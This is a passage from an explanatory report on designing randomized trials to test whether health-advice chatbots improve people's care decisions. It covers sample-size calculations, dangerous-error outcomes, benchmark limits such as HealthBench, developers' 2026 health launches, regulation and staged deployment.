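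### Three measurements on the same cases

The trial should measure the accuracy of the model alone, people without the chatbot, and people using it, on the same cases and with the same scoring. Researchers should randomly assign participants to use the chatbot or to a comparison group without it. To test the model alone, they should give it each full case many times, using the same model version and questions as in the trial. The model should reply in free text, and the researchers should decide beforehand how to convert each reply into an answer they can score.

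Each person can also do some cases with the chatbot and others without it, as in Lee and colleagues' question-answering task. This keeps differences between people out of the comparison, so the trial needs fewer participants. But someone who has just seen the chatbot ask how suddenly a headache began may think of that question in the next case, even without the chatbot. Separate groups are safer when people could carry over what they learn.

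### The main outcome and the dangerous errors

Researchers should choose one main outcome and publicly register how they will analyse it before collecting any data, as Bean and colleagues did for the Oxford trial. Otherwise they could measure accuracy, speed, confidence and satisfaction, and report only whichever improved. If a chatbot had no effect on any of ten independent outcomes, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

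For the health service, the main outcome would be the share of people who choose the right level of care. The plan should also state the smallest worthwhile improvement, so that nobody can later present a trivial gain as a success.

Average accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight. Users of two chatbots could both be right half the time, but one group might mistakenly see a doctor about a cold while the other stays at home with a brain haemorrhage. Researchers should therefore define dangerous errors in advance, such as choosing self-care in an emergency, and report them separately for each group. The control group will make some of these errors too, so comparing the groups shows whether the chatbot makes them more or less common.

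### Recording where answers go wrong

A developer can't tell from the final score what to fix. At every step, Lee and colleagues recorded what was on the screen and what the user did next, so they could replay whole sessions. The health service's log should show which facts each person reported, whether the chatbot asked for more, what it recommended, which other sources the person opened and what they chose.

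The table shows how such a log could locate the losses, using invented numbers for 800 conversations.

| Stage | Conversations still on course | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Person starts a conversation | 800 | |
| Chatbot has the decisive facts | 560 | 240 |
| Chatbot recommends the right care | 480 | 80 |
| Person chooses that care | 400 | 80 |

In this example, most of the losses occur before the chatbot has the facts, so better questions would probably help more than clearer recommendations. Some people will still reach the right answer after a conversation goes off course, and researchers should count them separately.

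Researchers can't prove from the log what would have happened if the chatbot had received the missing facts. They can rerun the 240 conversations with those facts added and see how many recommendations become correct, but the people who left the facts out may also be less likely to take the advice. The reliable test is to randomly assign some participants to a version of the chatbot that asks for the facts.

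### How many people to recruit

Suppose 43% of people choose the right level of care with their usual sources, the overall rate in the Oxford trial, and the health service would consider a rise to 50% worthwhile. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and test at the 5% significance level. The number of independent answers they need in each group is approximately

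n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The calculation gives

n = 7.84 × (0.2451 + 0.2500) ÷ 0.07² ≈ 790

The trial therefore needs about 1,580 people if each gives one answer. Detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many people, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

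The Oxford trial had 600 answers per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points. Many uplift trials are far smaller, with a median of 110 participants among those Paskov and colleagues discussed. With two equal groups and one right-or-wrong answer per participant, a trial of that size could reliably detect a rise from 43% only if it reached about 69%.

Asking each person for several answers saves on recruitment, but those answers are not independent. Someone who is good at judging symptoms will tend to get several cases right. If each person gives m answers, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two answers from the same person, the number of answers must grow by a factor of

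1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With a correlation of 0.2, chosen here for illustration, the numbers are as follows.

| Answers per person | Answers needed per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 790 | 790 |
| 2 | 948 | 474 |
| 10 | 2,212 | 221 |

Having each participant give ten answers would cut the number of people needed by almost three-quarters, although tired participants might start to guess. Treating those 2,212 answers as if each came from a different person would make the result look much more certain than it is.

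Researchers need a separate sample-size calculation for dangerous errors. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in such errors takes about 290 emergency answers per group. If one case in ten is an emergency, 790 answers include only 79 from emergencies. Researchers can add emergencies to the trial and then give them less weight in the average, so that the result still reflects the mix of cases expected in practice.

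Testing whether some groups of users benefit more than others takes about four times as many participants as measuring the main effect, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. If half the participants were over 60, the health service would need about 3,160 people in each arm of the trial to detect a 7-point difference in benefit between older and younger people.

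The same guidelines recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI, because early false positives could mislead a young field. In the example, this would raise the sample size from 790 to about 1,350 people per group. But the guidelines also suggest planning for a standardized effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when researchers have no better estimate. When about half of the answers are right, this equals 15 to 20 percentage points, so a trial planned that way would probably miss a 7-point improvement. It is better to base the sample size on the smallest improvement that would matter.

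*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes from a trial run with volunteers that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing whether uplift occurred. Describing a few sessions in detail can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. But the health service couldn't learn this way whether its chatbot raises accuracy from 43% to 50%, because a few dozen sessions are too few to detect a difference that small.

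### Why more people can't replace more cases

The 790 answers are enough only for a claim about the particular cases in the trial. A chatbot may help with chest pain and mislead people with headaches, so its average uplift depends on which cases the researchers happened to choose. If the cases are a random sample of those the service expects, the standard error of the uplift (its typical random error) is roughly

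Standard error = √(0.4951 ÷ n + τ² ÷ k)

The first term uses the sum from the earlier calculation and shrinks as the number of answers per group, n, grows. The second term depends only on τ (tau), which is how much the true uplift varies between cases, and on the number of cases, k. Detecting 7 points with 80% power requires a standard error of about 2.5 points.

If the true uplift varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15 points, an estimate of the average uplift from ten cases and 790 answers per group has a standard error of 5.4 points. Ten times as many people would reduce it only to 4.8, but spreading the original 790 answers over 100 cases would reduce it to 2.9. Each case would then have only about eight answers per group, too few to show which illnesses cause trouble. Measuring the average uplift and identifying those illnesses in the same trial therefore requires many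 cases and many people.

### Realism and control

Invented cases have an agreed answer and put nobody at risk, but participants don't have to notice that something is wrong, as people with real symptoms do. When participants have real symptoms, however, researchers may not learn the right answer until weeks later, if at all, and clinicians must be ready to step in. The health service could use invented cases for emergencies and follow a separate group of people with real but less urgent problems.

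Payment affects how hard people try. A flat fee gives participants little reason to read a long reply, while a bonus for right answers may bring their effort closer to that of someone who is worried. Paskov and colleagues warn that stronger incentives can tempt a control group to use forbidden tools. The researchers they interviewed suggested lending participants restricted laptops, letting them admit without penalty afterwards that they broke the rules, or designing incentives to follow the rules.

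Researchers must also decide whether to make people use the chatbot. Requiring at least one message, as the Oxford trial did, measures the effect of using the chatbot, while making it optional measures what a service would achieve by offering it. If the chatbot raised accuracy by 7 points among users but only 60% of people opened it, the average effect of the offer would be 4.2 points, and detecting that would take about 2,200 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends comparing everyone by assigned group, whether or not they used the AI, and estimating the effect among actual users as an additional check. Leaving out people who ignored the chatbot would undo the random assignment, because they may differ from those who opened it.

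Participants should get the same training the public will get, whether that is no instructions or a short video. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might gain little from AI at first but succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. To find out whether a video is worth making, the researchers could assign it at random within the chatbot group.

The chatbot may change during the trial. Another interviewed researcher noticed that a model began refusing more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone in the chatbot group at once, the comparison with the control group stays fair, but the result applies to a mixture of two versions. The best solution is to have the developer agree to keep one version fixed. Without that, researchers can send the chatbot the same few test messages every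 day to detect changes, and recruit both groups throughout the trial so that the season or the news affects them equally.

Researchers can rarely hide from participants that they are using AI, so participants' expectations may affect the result. The guidelines recommend giving the control group an interface that is identical apart from the AI. This helps isolate what the model contributes, but the health service is choosing a whole product, including its interface. Its researchers should instead keep the people scoring the answers from knowing which group each answer came from.

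### What a single session misses

An illness often lasts longer than a conversation. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients in China, with conditions ranging from chronic stomach pain to cancer, to keep a four-week diary of their LLM use and contact with clinicians. Of the 587 entries about consultations, 478 involved only LLMs, 29 only clinicians, and 80 both.

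A trial that ends when the user decides whether to seek care would capture only some of the ways patients use chatbots. It would cover the woman who asked two chatbots about her inflamed ear and went to hospital after both treated it as serious and recommended an examination with an otoscope. But it would miss what several other patients did. A woman with thyroid cancer had an LLM compare three surgical options before she chose one with her doctors. Another, recovering from surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, asked every day about her recovery, food, sleep and exercise. A third saw a doctor about a fever, and when blood tests found no cause, she worked through a chatbot's list of possible causes by herself.

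People who return to a chatbot can correct an early mistake, or build on it for weeks. They can also compare sources, and 12 of the 25 patients used more than one LLM. A single-session trial of one chatbot might therefore overstate the harm from a wrong answer that a second chatbot or a doctor would have corrected. It might also miss harm that accumulates. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a pattern of replies that each look harmless can, when repeated over a long period, make someone dependent on the chatbot or delay their search for professional help.

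The diary study can't show how often any of this happens. Cao and colleagues recruited people who already used LLMs and expected several medical visits, and most were young women with university degrees. Participants earned $1.50 for each diary entry about a consultation but nothing for reporting that they hadn't had one, which may have encouraged them to consult chatbots more often. The researchers also introduced them to various LLMs at the start. The study had no control group, and patients saying they were helped doesn't establish that the advice was right.

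Longer studies also lose more participants. Of the 42 people who started, seven withdrew or lost contact, and the researchers excluded ten whose entries were too short or irrelevant. Some of those ten may have had little use for a chatbot, and excluding them would make LLMs look more central to patients' lives than they are. If the health service lost or excluded participants at the same rate, it would have to recruit about 1,330 people per group to finish with 790. It would also have to check whether more people dropped out of one group than the other.

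As a practical compromise, researchers could keep the single-session decision as the main outcome and contact every participant again after a few weeks. With participants' consent, they could also check medical records to see what care each person received, how soon, and whether that person had to switch to a different kind of care.

### What to report

Reporting guidelines help readers recognize a weak design, though they can't repair one. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) present CHART, a checklist with 12 items and 39 subitems, in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*. They first reviewed 137 studies of chatbots' health advice and found that fewer than 40% reported basic details such as the date of the queries or the number of chat sessions. Then 531 people, including clinicians, researchers, journal editors and patients, rated the candidate items, and a panel of 48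 settled the final list.

Under CHART, researchers should report the exact model and version, the dates and places of the queries, the prompts, all of the chatbot's replies, the standard for a correct answer, and how they chose the sample size. They should also say whether the evaluators knew which chatbot they were judging and report any harmful or misleading replies.

A study can follow CHART without involving any users. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* did so, scoring chatbots' replies to standard prompts about patients' outlook. The researchers state clearly that they enrolled no patients and that the results are not evidence of patient outcomes. Someone who saw only that the study complied with CHART could easily miss that it involved no users.

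Huo and colleagues say that CHART doesn't cover randomized trials or studies that follow patients over time. Until they publish extensions, they recommend combining it with CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomized trials, or STROBE, its equivalent for observational studies. The health service would therefore use CHART to describe the chatbot and CONSORT to report what happened to the participants, including everyone who dropped out.

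*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has 33 guidelines, which include reporting updates to the model, use of AI by the control group and any support from AI companies. Nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better studies, and a small team would struggle to meet them all. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks researchers to state plainly what their sample was large enough to show, which even a pilot study can do.

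### Making trials faster and cheaper

Developers may object that the model a trial tests will be out of date by the time the trial ends. Trials in which people work in a laboratory for weeks, or follow an illness for months, are slow and expensive. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that rerunning a trial on a new model, unlike rerunning a benchmark, requires new participants.

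Short trials that test people's decisions are much quicker. The Oxford researchers collected all their answers within about three months, and most of the delay before publication came after the last answer. They paid each participant £2.25, so 1,580 people would cost about £3,600, plus a lot more for recruitment, software, doctors' time and analysis. A developer whose product will be used by millions of people can afford such a trial, and can act on the results before a journal publishes them.

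Writing realistic cases and getting doctors to agree on the answers is expensive, so several of the interviewed researchers proposed shared libraries of tasks that many studies could reuse. A library could include 100 or more cases, which would help with the shortage of scenarios. Its owners should keep some cases unpublished, since a model may otherwise be trained on the answers. Each study would still need a new control group, because people's usual sources and their skill with AI keep changing.

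Adaptive designs use early results to change a trial according to rules fixed in advance. Researchers can stop early if a chatbot is clearly helping or doing harm. These early checks require a stricter significance threshold, because checking five times at the usual 5% level raises the risk of a false positive to about 14%. Researchers can also test several versions of a chatbot against one control group. Testing three versions in separate trials would need about 4,740 people, but a single trial with a shared control group would need about 3,160. The researchers could also drop a version that was doing badly.

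If the health service can't introduce its chatbot everywhere at once, it can also choose the order of regions at random and compare the early ones with those still waiting. The participants would then be real users with their own problems. The service would need many regions, because outcomes are not independent among people who share doctors and hospitals.

Simulated users can shorten the preparation by revealing a confusing instruction or a broken link before researchers pay any participants. But simulated patients have poorly predicted which cases real people find hard, so researchers should check the simulator's predictions against each new human trial and stop relying on it where those predictions are wrong.

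Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar use for tests without a simulated user. Once experiments with people have shown that a model behaviour affects them, developers can check new models for that behaviour alone. For example, if a trial showed that people choose better care when the chatbot asks about danger signs first, a developer could check within minutes whether each updated version still does so. Another trial would be necessary after a major change to the chatbot or its users, because the questions might no longer have the same effect.

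## What should a decision to deploy rest on?

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all introduced health features for the public in 2026. The evidence OpenAI and Microsoft cited for theirs is mostly about the quality of the replies, with very little about what people decided after reading them. A health service that tested its chatbot against people's usual sources would have evidence that OpenAI didn't report at launch.

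### What developers published in 2026

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' output over 600,000 times. The company evaluated the model behind the product with HealthBench, its own collection of health conversations.

In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) added a comparison with doctors. Physicians wrote replies to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians reviewed 3,500 replies and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by physicians, including for how much they would help with a health decision. The result is impressive, but it shows only what experts thought would help, because no patients read the replies and chose what to do.

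The same statement reports that the share of health replies with a suspected factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but it doesn't give the starting rate. A 71% fall from 10% leaves 2.9%, or 29 million suspect replies per billion, while the same fall from 1% leaves 0.29%, or 2.9 million.

When OpenAI opened the product to all US adults in July, it reported that every GPT-5.6 model had beaten GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional. That benchmark consists of 525 cases in which the model replies to a clinician (*InclusionMed*, 2026). A clinician knows which facts to supply and can often recognize an implausible answer, so the result is weak evidence for a product aimed at patients.

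In January, Anthropic began letting patients ask Claude about their own medical records (Kahn, 2026). Microsoft launched Copilot Health in March after a review by more than 230 physicians from 24 countries (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes the gradual release as a way to "learn from real users". It could serve that purpose very well if Microsoft chose at random who got access first and then asked everyone what care they had sought.

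Google came closest to measuring the effect on users. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of the Google Health app to one of two chatbots, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One guided users through preparing for a doctor's appointment, and the other had minimal instructions. Afterwards, 73.8% of people who used the guiding chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the others.

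The study measured how prepared people felt, and everyone in it had a chatbot, so it can't show whether either version worked better than a list of questions on paper. The researchers randomized 5,960 people, but only 802 had a conversation that counted in the analysis. Only 59 follow-up responses came from people who had since seen a clinician, too few to show whether the appointments went better. Tan and colleagues also found no significant correlation between patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversation. A developer therefore can't use one rating in place of the other, and neither rating measures what patients decide.

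### How HealthBench scores a reply

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, each with a list of criteria that physicians wrote for it. As Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, describe, the tested model receives the conversation so far and writes the next reply. A second model then decides whether the reply meets each criterion. Faults can carry negative points. The score is

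Score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available

An invented list for the woman with the swollen calf might give a reply 8 points for telling her to get examined that day, 5 for asking about travel and medication, 4 for explaining the possible causes and 3 for plain language. A reply that does everything except send her to a doctor would score 12 out of 20 (60%), while one that only sends her to a doctor, in plain language, would score 11 (55%). Physicians could prevent this by giving the urgent advice more points, but *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's weights have no transparent justification.

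Averages can also hide unreliable replies. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), models' worst-case scores on HealthBench were about a third lower than their averages. Developers can deal with this by reporting serious errors separately, as OpenAI did in its chart for GPT-5 (2025). The error rate in urgent situations was 20.6% for GPT-4o and 0.4% for GPT-5 with reasoning on. This improvement in the replies is a good reason to expect better results than the Oxford trial found, but nobody has yet measured how much it helps users.

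HealthBench scores also depend on which model does the grading. Flathers and colleagues had three models grade 20 others on the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health. The graders ranked the 20 models almost identically, but the most lenient gave scores about 12 points higher than the strictest, which is more than the difference between the first-ranked model and the fifteenth. A buyer can therefore compare HealthBench scores only if the same grader produced them. Flathers and colleagues also warn against treating the scores as evidence that a model is safe or effective for mental health support.

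HealthBench fixes the earlier part of each conversation in advance. A model can earn points for asking a good question, but the patient never answers it, and no one acts on the model's reply.

Some gaps come from the choice of benchmark questions. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined 18,707 consumer queries from six widely used benchmarks and found gaps in four areas: the range of people represented, the management of chronic disease, the interpretation of clinical documents, and mental health crises. Interpreting clinical documents is one of the main services the new products offer.

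### What medical researchers have tested

Independent research doesn't fill the gap. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 PubMed records from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 296 (2.5%) had a randomized, controlled or prospective design, including 84 randomized trials. These figures don't show who took part, but many trials test doctors or students, so the share that tested laypeople making their own decisions is probably much smaller.

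The trials also tend to use old models. The median randomized trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for preprints (papers released before peer review). Of the 58 randomized trials that named a model in the title or abstract, 62% tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating.

These figures may make the trials look older than they are. The researchers classified models from titles and abstracts, and they grouped "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5. A trial of GPT-4o that was described only as a trial of ChatGPT could therefore count as a test of a discontinued model. This uncertainty is partly due to incomplete reporting, since only half of the 58 trials gave enough detail to identify the version.

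### A government chatbot

The US government launched America.gov, a chatbot for the public, on 29 September 2026. Gounder (2026) reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that it promises answers "only from official government sources". The same day, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

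Neither statement shows whether people will make better decisions with America.gov. Official sources can be incomplete or out of date, and a chatbot can misreport a correct page, as the Alaska court system's assistant did. Kennedy's claim was about AI's knowledge, but the models' knowledge didn't help the people in the Oxford trial. Gounder, a physician, put 37 health questions to America.gov and found both right and wrong answers. The test was a useful check of the replies, but it didn't measure the decisions the public would make after reading them.

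America.gov also changed almost immediately. It first contradicted some of President Trump's claims, including the false claim that he won the 2020 election, and then stopped answering certain political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reported that some users got answers while others got refusals. These reports show that a test from launch day can be out of date by the next day, and that two people can get different versions of the same public service, though they concern politics and don't show that any health advice changed.

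### What regulators require

Whether a product is a medical device under United States, United Kingdom or European Union law depends heavily on what its maker intends it to do. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease is generally a medical device, but a general-purpose chatbot that can do the same things may not be.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. It also exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if health professionals use it and can check the reasons for its recommendations. Under those terms, neither exemption would cover an app that told patients whether to go to hospital. The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health* reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relaxed its rules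 on decision support from wearable devices in early 2026 so that more AI health tools can reach consumers.

OpenAI's January announcement states that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Such a statement helps keep a product outside medical device law, but it isn't conclusive, because the FDA can also consider how the company advertises the product. The boundary is hard to draw in practice because ChatGPT Health also advises people on how urgently to see a clinician, which can determine whether they get treatment in time. According to the same announcement, physicians helped shape that advice.

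EU law places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least the second-lowest of four risk classes, so an outside body must assess it and the maker must have clinical evidence. Once the relevant provisions apply, the EU's AI Act will add duties such as human oversight for devices that need an outside assessment. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also starts from the maker's stated purpose. National Health Service organisations in England must also identify and manage clinical risks when they introduce health software. OpenAI initially left the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area out of the ChatGPT Health launch without giving a reason.

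Even a product regulated as a medical device may not have been tested for its effect on users' decisions. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. The Next Web notes that Copilot Health launched outside HIPAA, the US health privacy law, but complying with HIPAA would protect patients' records without showing whether the advice helped them. It is easier to regulate what a product claims to be than what people do with it, as with the rules on practising law without a licence.

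Courts may end up setting some of the requirements for deployment. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026. Winters alleges that GPT-4o dismissed symptoms as not dangerous, which led to a six-week delay in treatment and a nearly fatal blood clot in the lungs. The suit asks the court to halt OpenAI's health product until independent auditors verify that it is safe. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that treating a chatbot as the only explanation for someone's medical decisions oversimplifies the issue. These are allegations about an old model, and one case can't show how often such harm occurs.

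### Should user trials come first?

In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Mahdi compares chatbots to new medicines, which must go through clinical trials, and argues that AI systems need rigorous testing with "diverse, real users". The comparison is strongest on the central point, that a model's score doesn't establish the model's effect on users, just as a drug's effect in a test tube doesn't establish its effect in patients.

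The comparison with drug approval is weaker on what happens before approval. Patients can't usually take a drug until regulators approve it, whereas hundreds of millions of people already ask general chatbots about their health. If a regulator blocked a dedicated health product, many of them would ask a general chatbot the same questions. OpenAI found that even among early users with access to a separate health space in ChatGPT, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it. A rule that covered only dedicated health products would therefore miss most of the use it was meant to control.

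Supporters of wide access also point to people who have nobody else to ask. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* reports that uninsured people use AI for health disproportionately often, and that health questions to Microsoft's Copilot peak in the evening, when most clinics are closed. For someone who can't afford a doctor, the alternative may be a web search or doing nothing. This is a good argument for including such people in trials and comparing the chatbot with the alternatives available to them. It doesn't show that the chatbot helps them, and they may have fewer chances to catch a mistake before it does harm.

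The objection that models change faster than trials can finish is only partly right. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that, when a model family was still receiving updates, randomized trials tested models no older than those in other kinds of study. Only 22 trials fit that description, but the result suggests that researchers' choice of model explains much of the delay. The team recommends designing trials so that the model can be replaced. Tests of decisions, like the Oxford trial, also needn't take years.

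Whether a trial is worth the wait depends on how likely the product is to help and how long the result will stay useful. Suppose a chatbot would influence 100,000 decisions a month, with a 60% chance of adding 4,000 right decisions and a 40% chance of removing 4,000. Launching at once gives an expected gain of 800 right decisions a month (0.6 × 4,000 − 0.4 × 4,000). If the chatbot launches only after a four-month trial shows that it helps, the expected gain after the trial is 2,400 a month (0.6 × 4,000).

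Over two years, launching at once yields 19,200 extra right decisions, and running the trial first yields 48,000. If the chatbot lasts only six months and the trial's result doesn't apply to its successor, both choices yield 4,800. If there were already a 95% chance that the chatbot helped, launching at once would be better even over two years, yielding 86,400 extra right decisions rather than 76,000. The calculation assumes that the trial gives the right answer and that nobody would notice the harm without it, both of which favour running the trial.

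The case for requiring a trial before deployment is strongest when an organisation endorses a chatbot, sends people to it for decisions that could harm them, and can offer a decent alternative during the trial. A health service replacing a telephone line meets all three conditions. The case is weaker for a general chatbot that people already use, because no one can restore the situation before its launch. Its developer can still randomly assign consenting users to the new or current version and follow up on what both groups decide.

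### What evidence each stage needs

No single test is enough to support a decision to deploy, so the health service should proceed in stages and, before it sees any results, set the conditions for stopping.

| Stage | What it can show | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the model alone and with simulated users | Obvious faults in the chatbot | It misses emergencies that a patient describes clearly |
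| Randomized trial with real users | Whether people decide better than with their usual sources | No worthwhile gain, or more dangerous errors |
| Supervised pilot | Whether it works with real symptoms and real clinics | Clinicians have to step in more often than the agreed limit |
| Monitoring after launch | Whether the benefit lasts | Dangerous errors or other harms exceed the agreed limit |

The first stage takes few resources and can prevent a lot of harm. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India with simulated users modelled on the people each chatbot served. The tests revealed failures when users played down their symptoms, and the developers fixed these before release or, for chatbots already in use, before expanding them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting a model ask questions and giving it scripted answers before scoring the level of care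 it suggests.

A developer can also find inconsistent answers in an afternoon by repeating the same request. A Washington Post columnist gave ChatGPT Health years of Apple Watch data and asked it to grade his heart health, according to MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026). It gave him an F, and then a different grade each time he uploaded the same data. Two doctors told him that he was quite healthy.

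After a successful trial with invented cases, a pilot with real patients adds conditions the trial left out, such as fear, pain and a clinic with no free appointments. A clinician should watch the conversations, as in Google's study of AMIE, and be able to correct dangerous advice before anyone acts on it. A pilot of ordinary size can't rule out rare disasters. The service would need about 3,000 conversations without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

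For that reason, monitoring has to continue, and it has to track what users do as well as what the chatbot tells them. Automatic checks of the kind OpenAI runs can detect a false statement, but not that someone read a correct one and stayed at home. The service could ask a random sample of users after a week what they did, and keep offering the old questionnaire to a small, randomly chosen group. If missed emergencies rose in both groups, the cause might be a bad flu season. A rise only among chatbot users would be a reason to withdraw the chatbot, which the service can do only if it has kept the old system working.

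A chatbot that tells people whether to call an ambulance needs all four stages, but one that explains what a cholesterol test measures probably doesn't.

### An invented choice between two tools

Suppose a health service is choosing between two chatbots. In this invented example, Tool A alone chooses the right level of care in 90% of cases, and Tool B in 80%. In a trial, 50% of people using A and 60% of those using B choose the right level of care, compared with 55% of those using their normal sources.

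A would score higher on a benchmark, but it has an interaction gap of 40 points and an uplift of −5, while B has a gap of 20 and an uplift of +5. Judged by users' average accuracy, the service should choose B, and offering nothing would be better than offering A.

Suppose A's users often go to hospital unnecessarily but rarely stay at home in an emergency, while B's users make fewer mistakes overall but stay at home in an emergency more often.

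| For every 10,000 people (invented) | Usual sources | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right level of care | 5,500 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Ordinary errors | 4,460 | 4,980 | 3,900 |
| Dangerous errors | 40 | 20 | 100 |

If a dangerous error does w times as much harm as an ordinary one, then

Total harm = ordinary errors + w × dangerous errors

Compared with using neither, B leads to 560 fewer ordinary errors but 60 more dangerous ones, so it does the least harm only if w is below about 9.3 (560 / 60). A leads to 20 fewer dangerous errors but 520 more ordinary ones, so it does the least harm if w is above 26 (520 / 20). Between 9.3 and 26, the service should choose neither. If a missed brain haemorrhage is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, A is the best of the three options, even though its users are right least often.

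The value of w is a judgement about how many wasted journeys and crowded waiting rooms are worth one avoided disaster, so no trial can supply it. The service should make that judgement publicly before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick whichever value favours the tool it already prefers.

An ordinary trial might also be too small to show whether A leads to fewer dangerous errors than people's usual sources. With 790 people per group, there would be about two dangerous errors with A, three with usual sources and eight with B. Distinguishing A from usual sources would take roughly 11,700 people per group. But if 2% of cases are emergencies, and all the dangerous errors happen in those, people mishandle 10% of emergencies with A, 20% with their usual sources and 50% with B. A separate test using only emergencies could distinguish A from usual sources with about 200 answers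 per group.

### Which changes should trigger a new test

A new model is the obvious reason to test again, and a developer's assurance that it is better isn't enough. Flathers and colleagues found that the newest model in three leading families scored lower than its predecessor on the mental health part of HealthBench. Scores fell from 62.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 59.1% for Claude Fable 5, from 62.7% for Kimi K2.6 to 56.8% for Kimi K3, and from 62.4% for GPT-5.5 to 61.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the GPT difference is small enough to be doubtful. All three families had improved on general benchmarks.

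Changing a chatbot's instructions can matter as much as changing its model. Tan and colleagues compared chatbots that differed only in their hidden instructions, and this difference raised the share of people who felt prepared by 17 points. If an edit makes a chatbot ask fewer questions or recommend less urgent care, the result of an earlier trial could no longer apply, even if the model stays the same.

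The health service should therefore repeat the cheap tests after every change and compare the results with those of the version that real people tried. It should run a new trial with users if the developer replaces the model, or if the chatbot now asks for different facts, gives noticeably different advice about urgency, or presents its advice in a new layout. Connecting the chatbot to medical records should also trigger a trial, since users may report less if they assume it already has the information. The service should also run a trial before offering the chatbot in another language or for a new kind of decision, such as whether to stop taking a medicine. Correcting a telephone number shouldn't require a trial. The service can't test changes it doesn't know about, so the contract should require the developer to give notice and let the service keep the old version until testing is complete.

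Some reasons to retest have nothing to do with the chatbot. Tool B's uplift would disappear if people's usual sources improved by 5 points.
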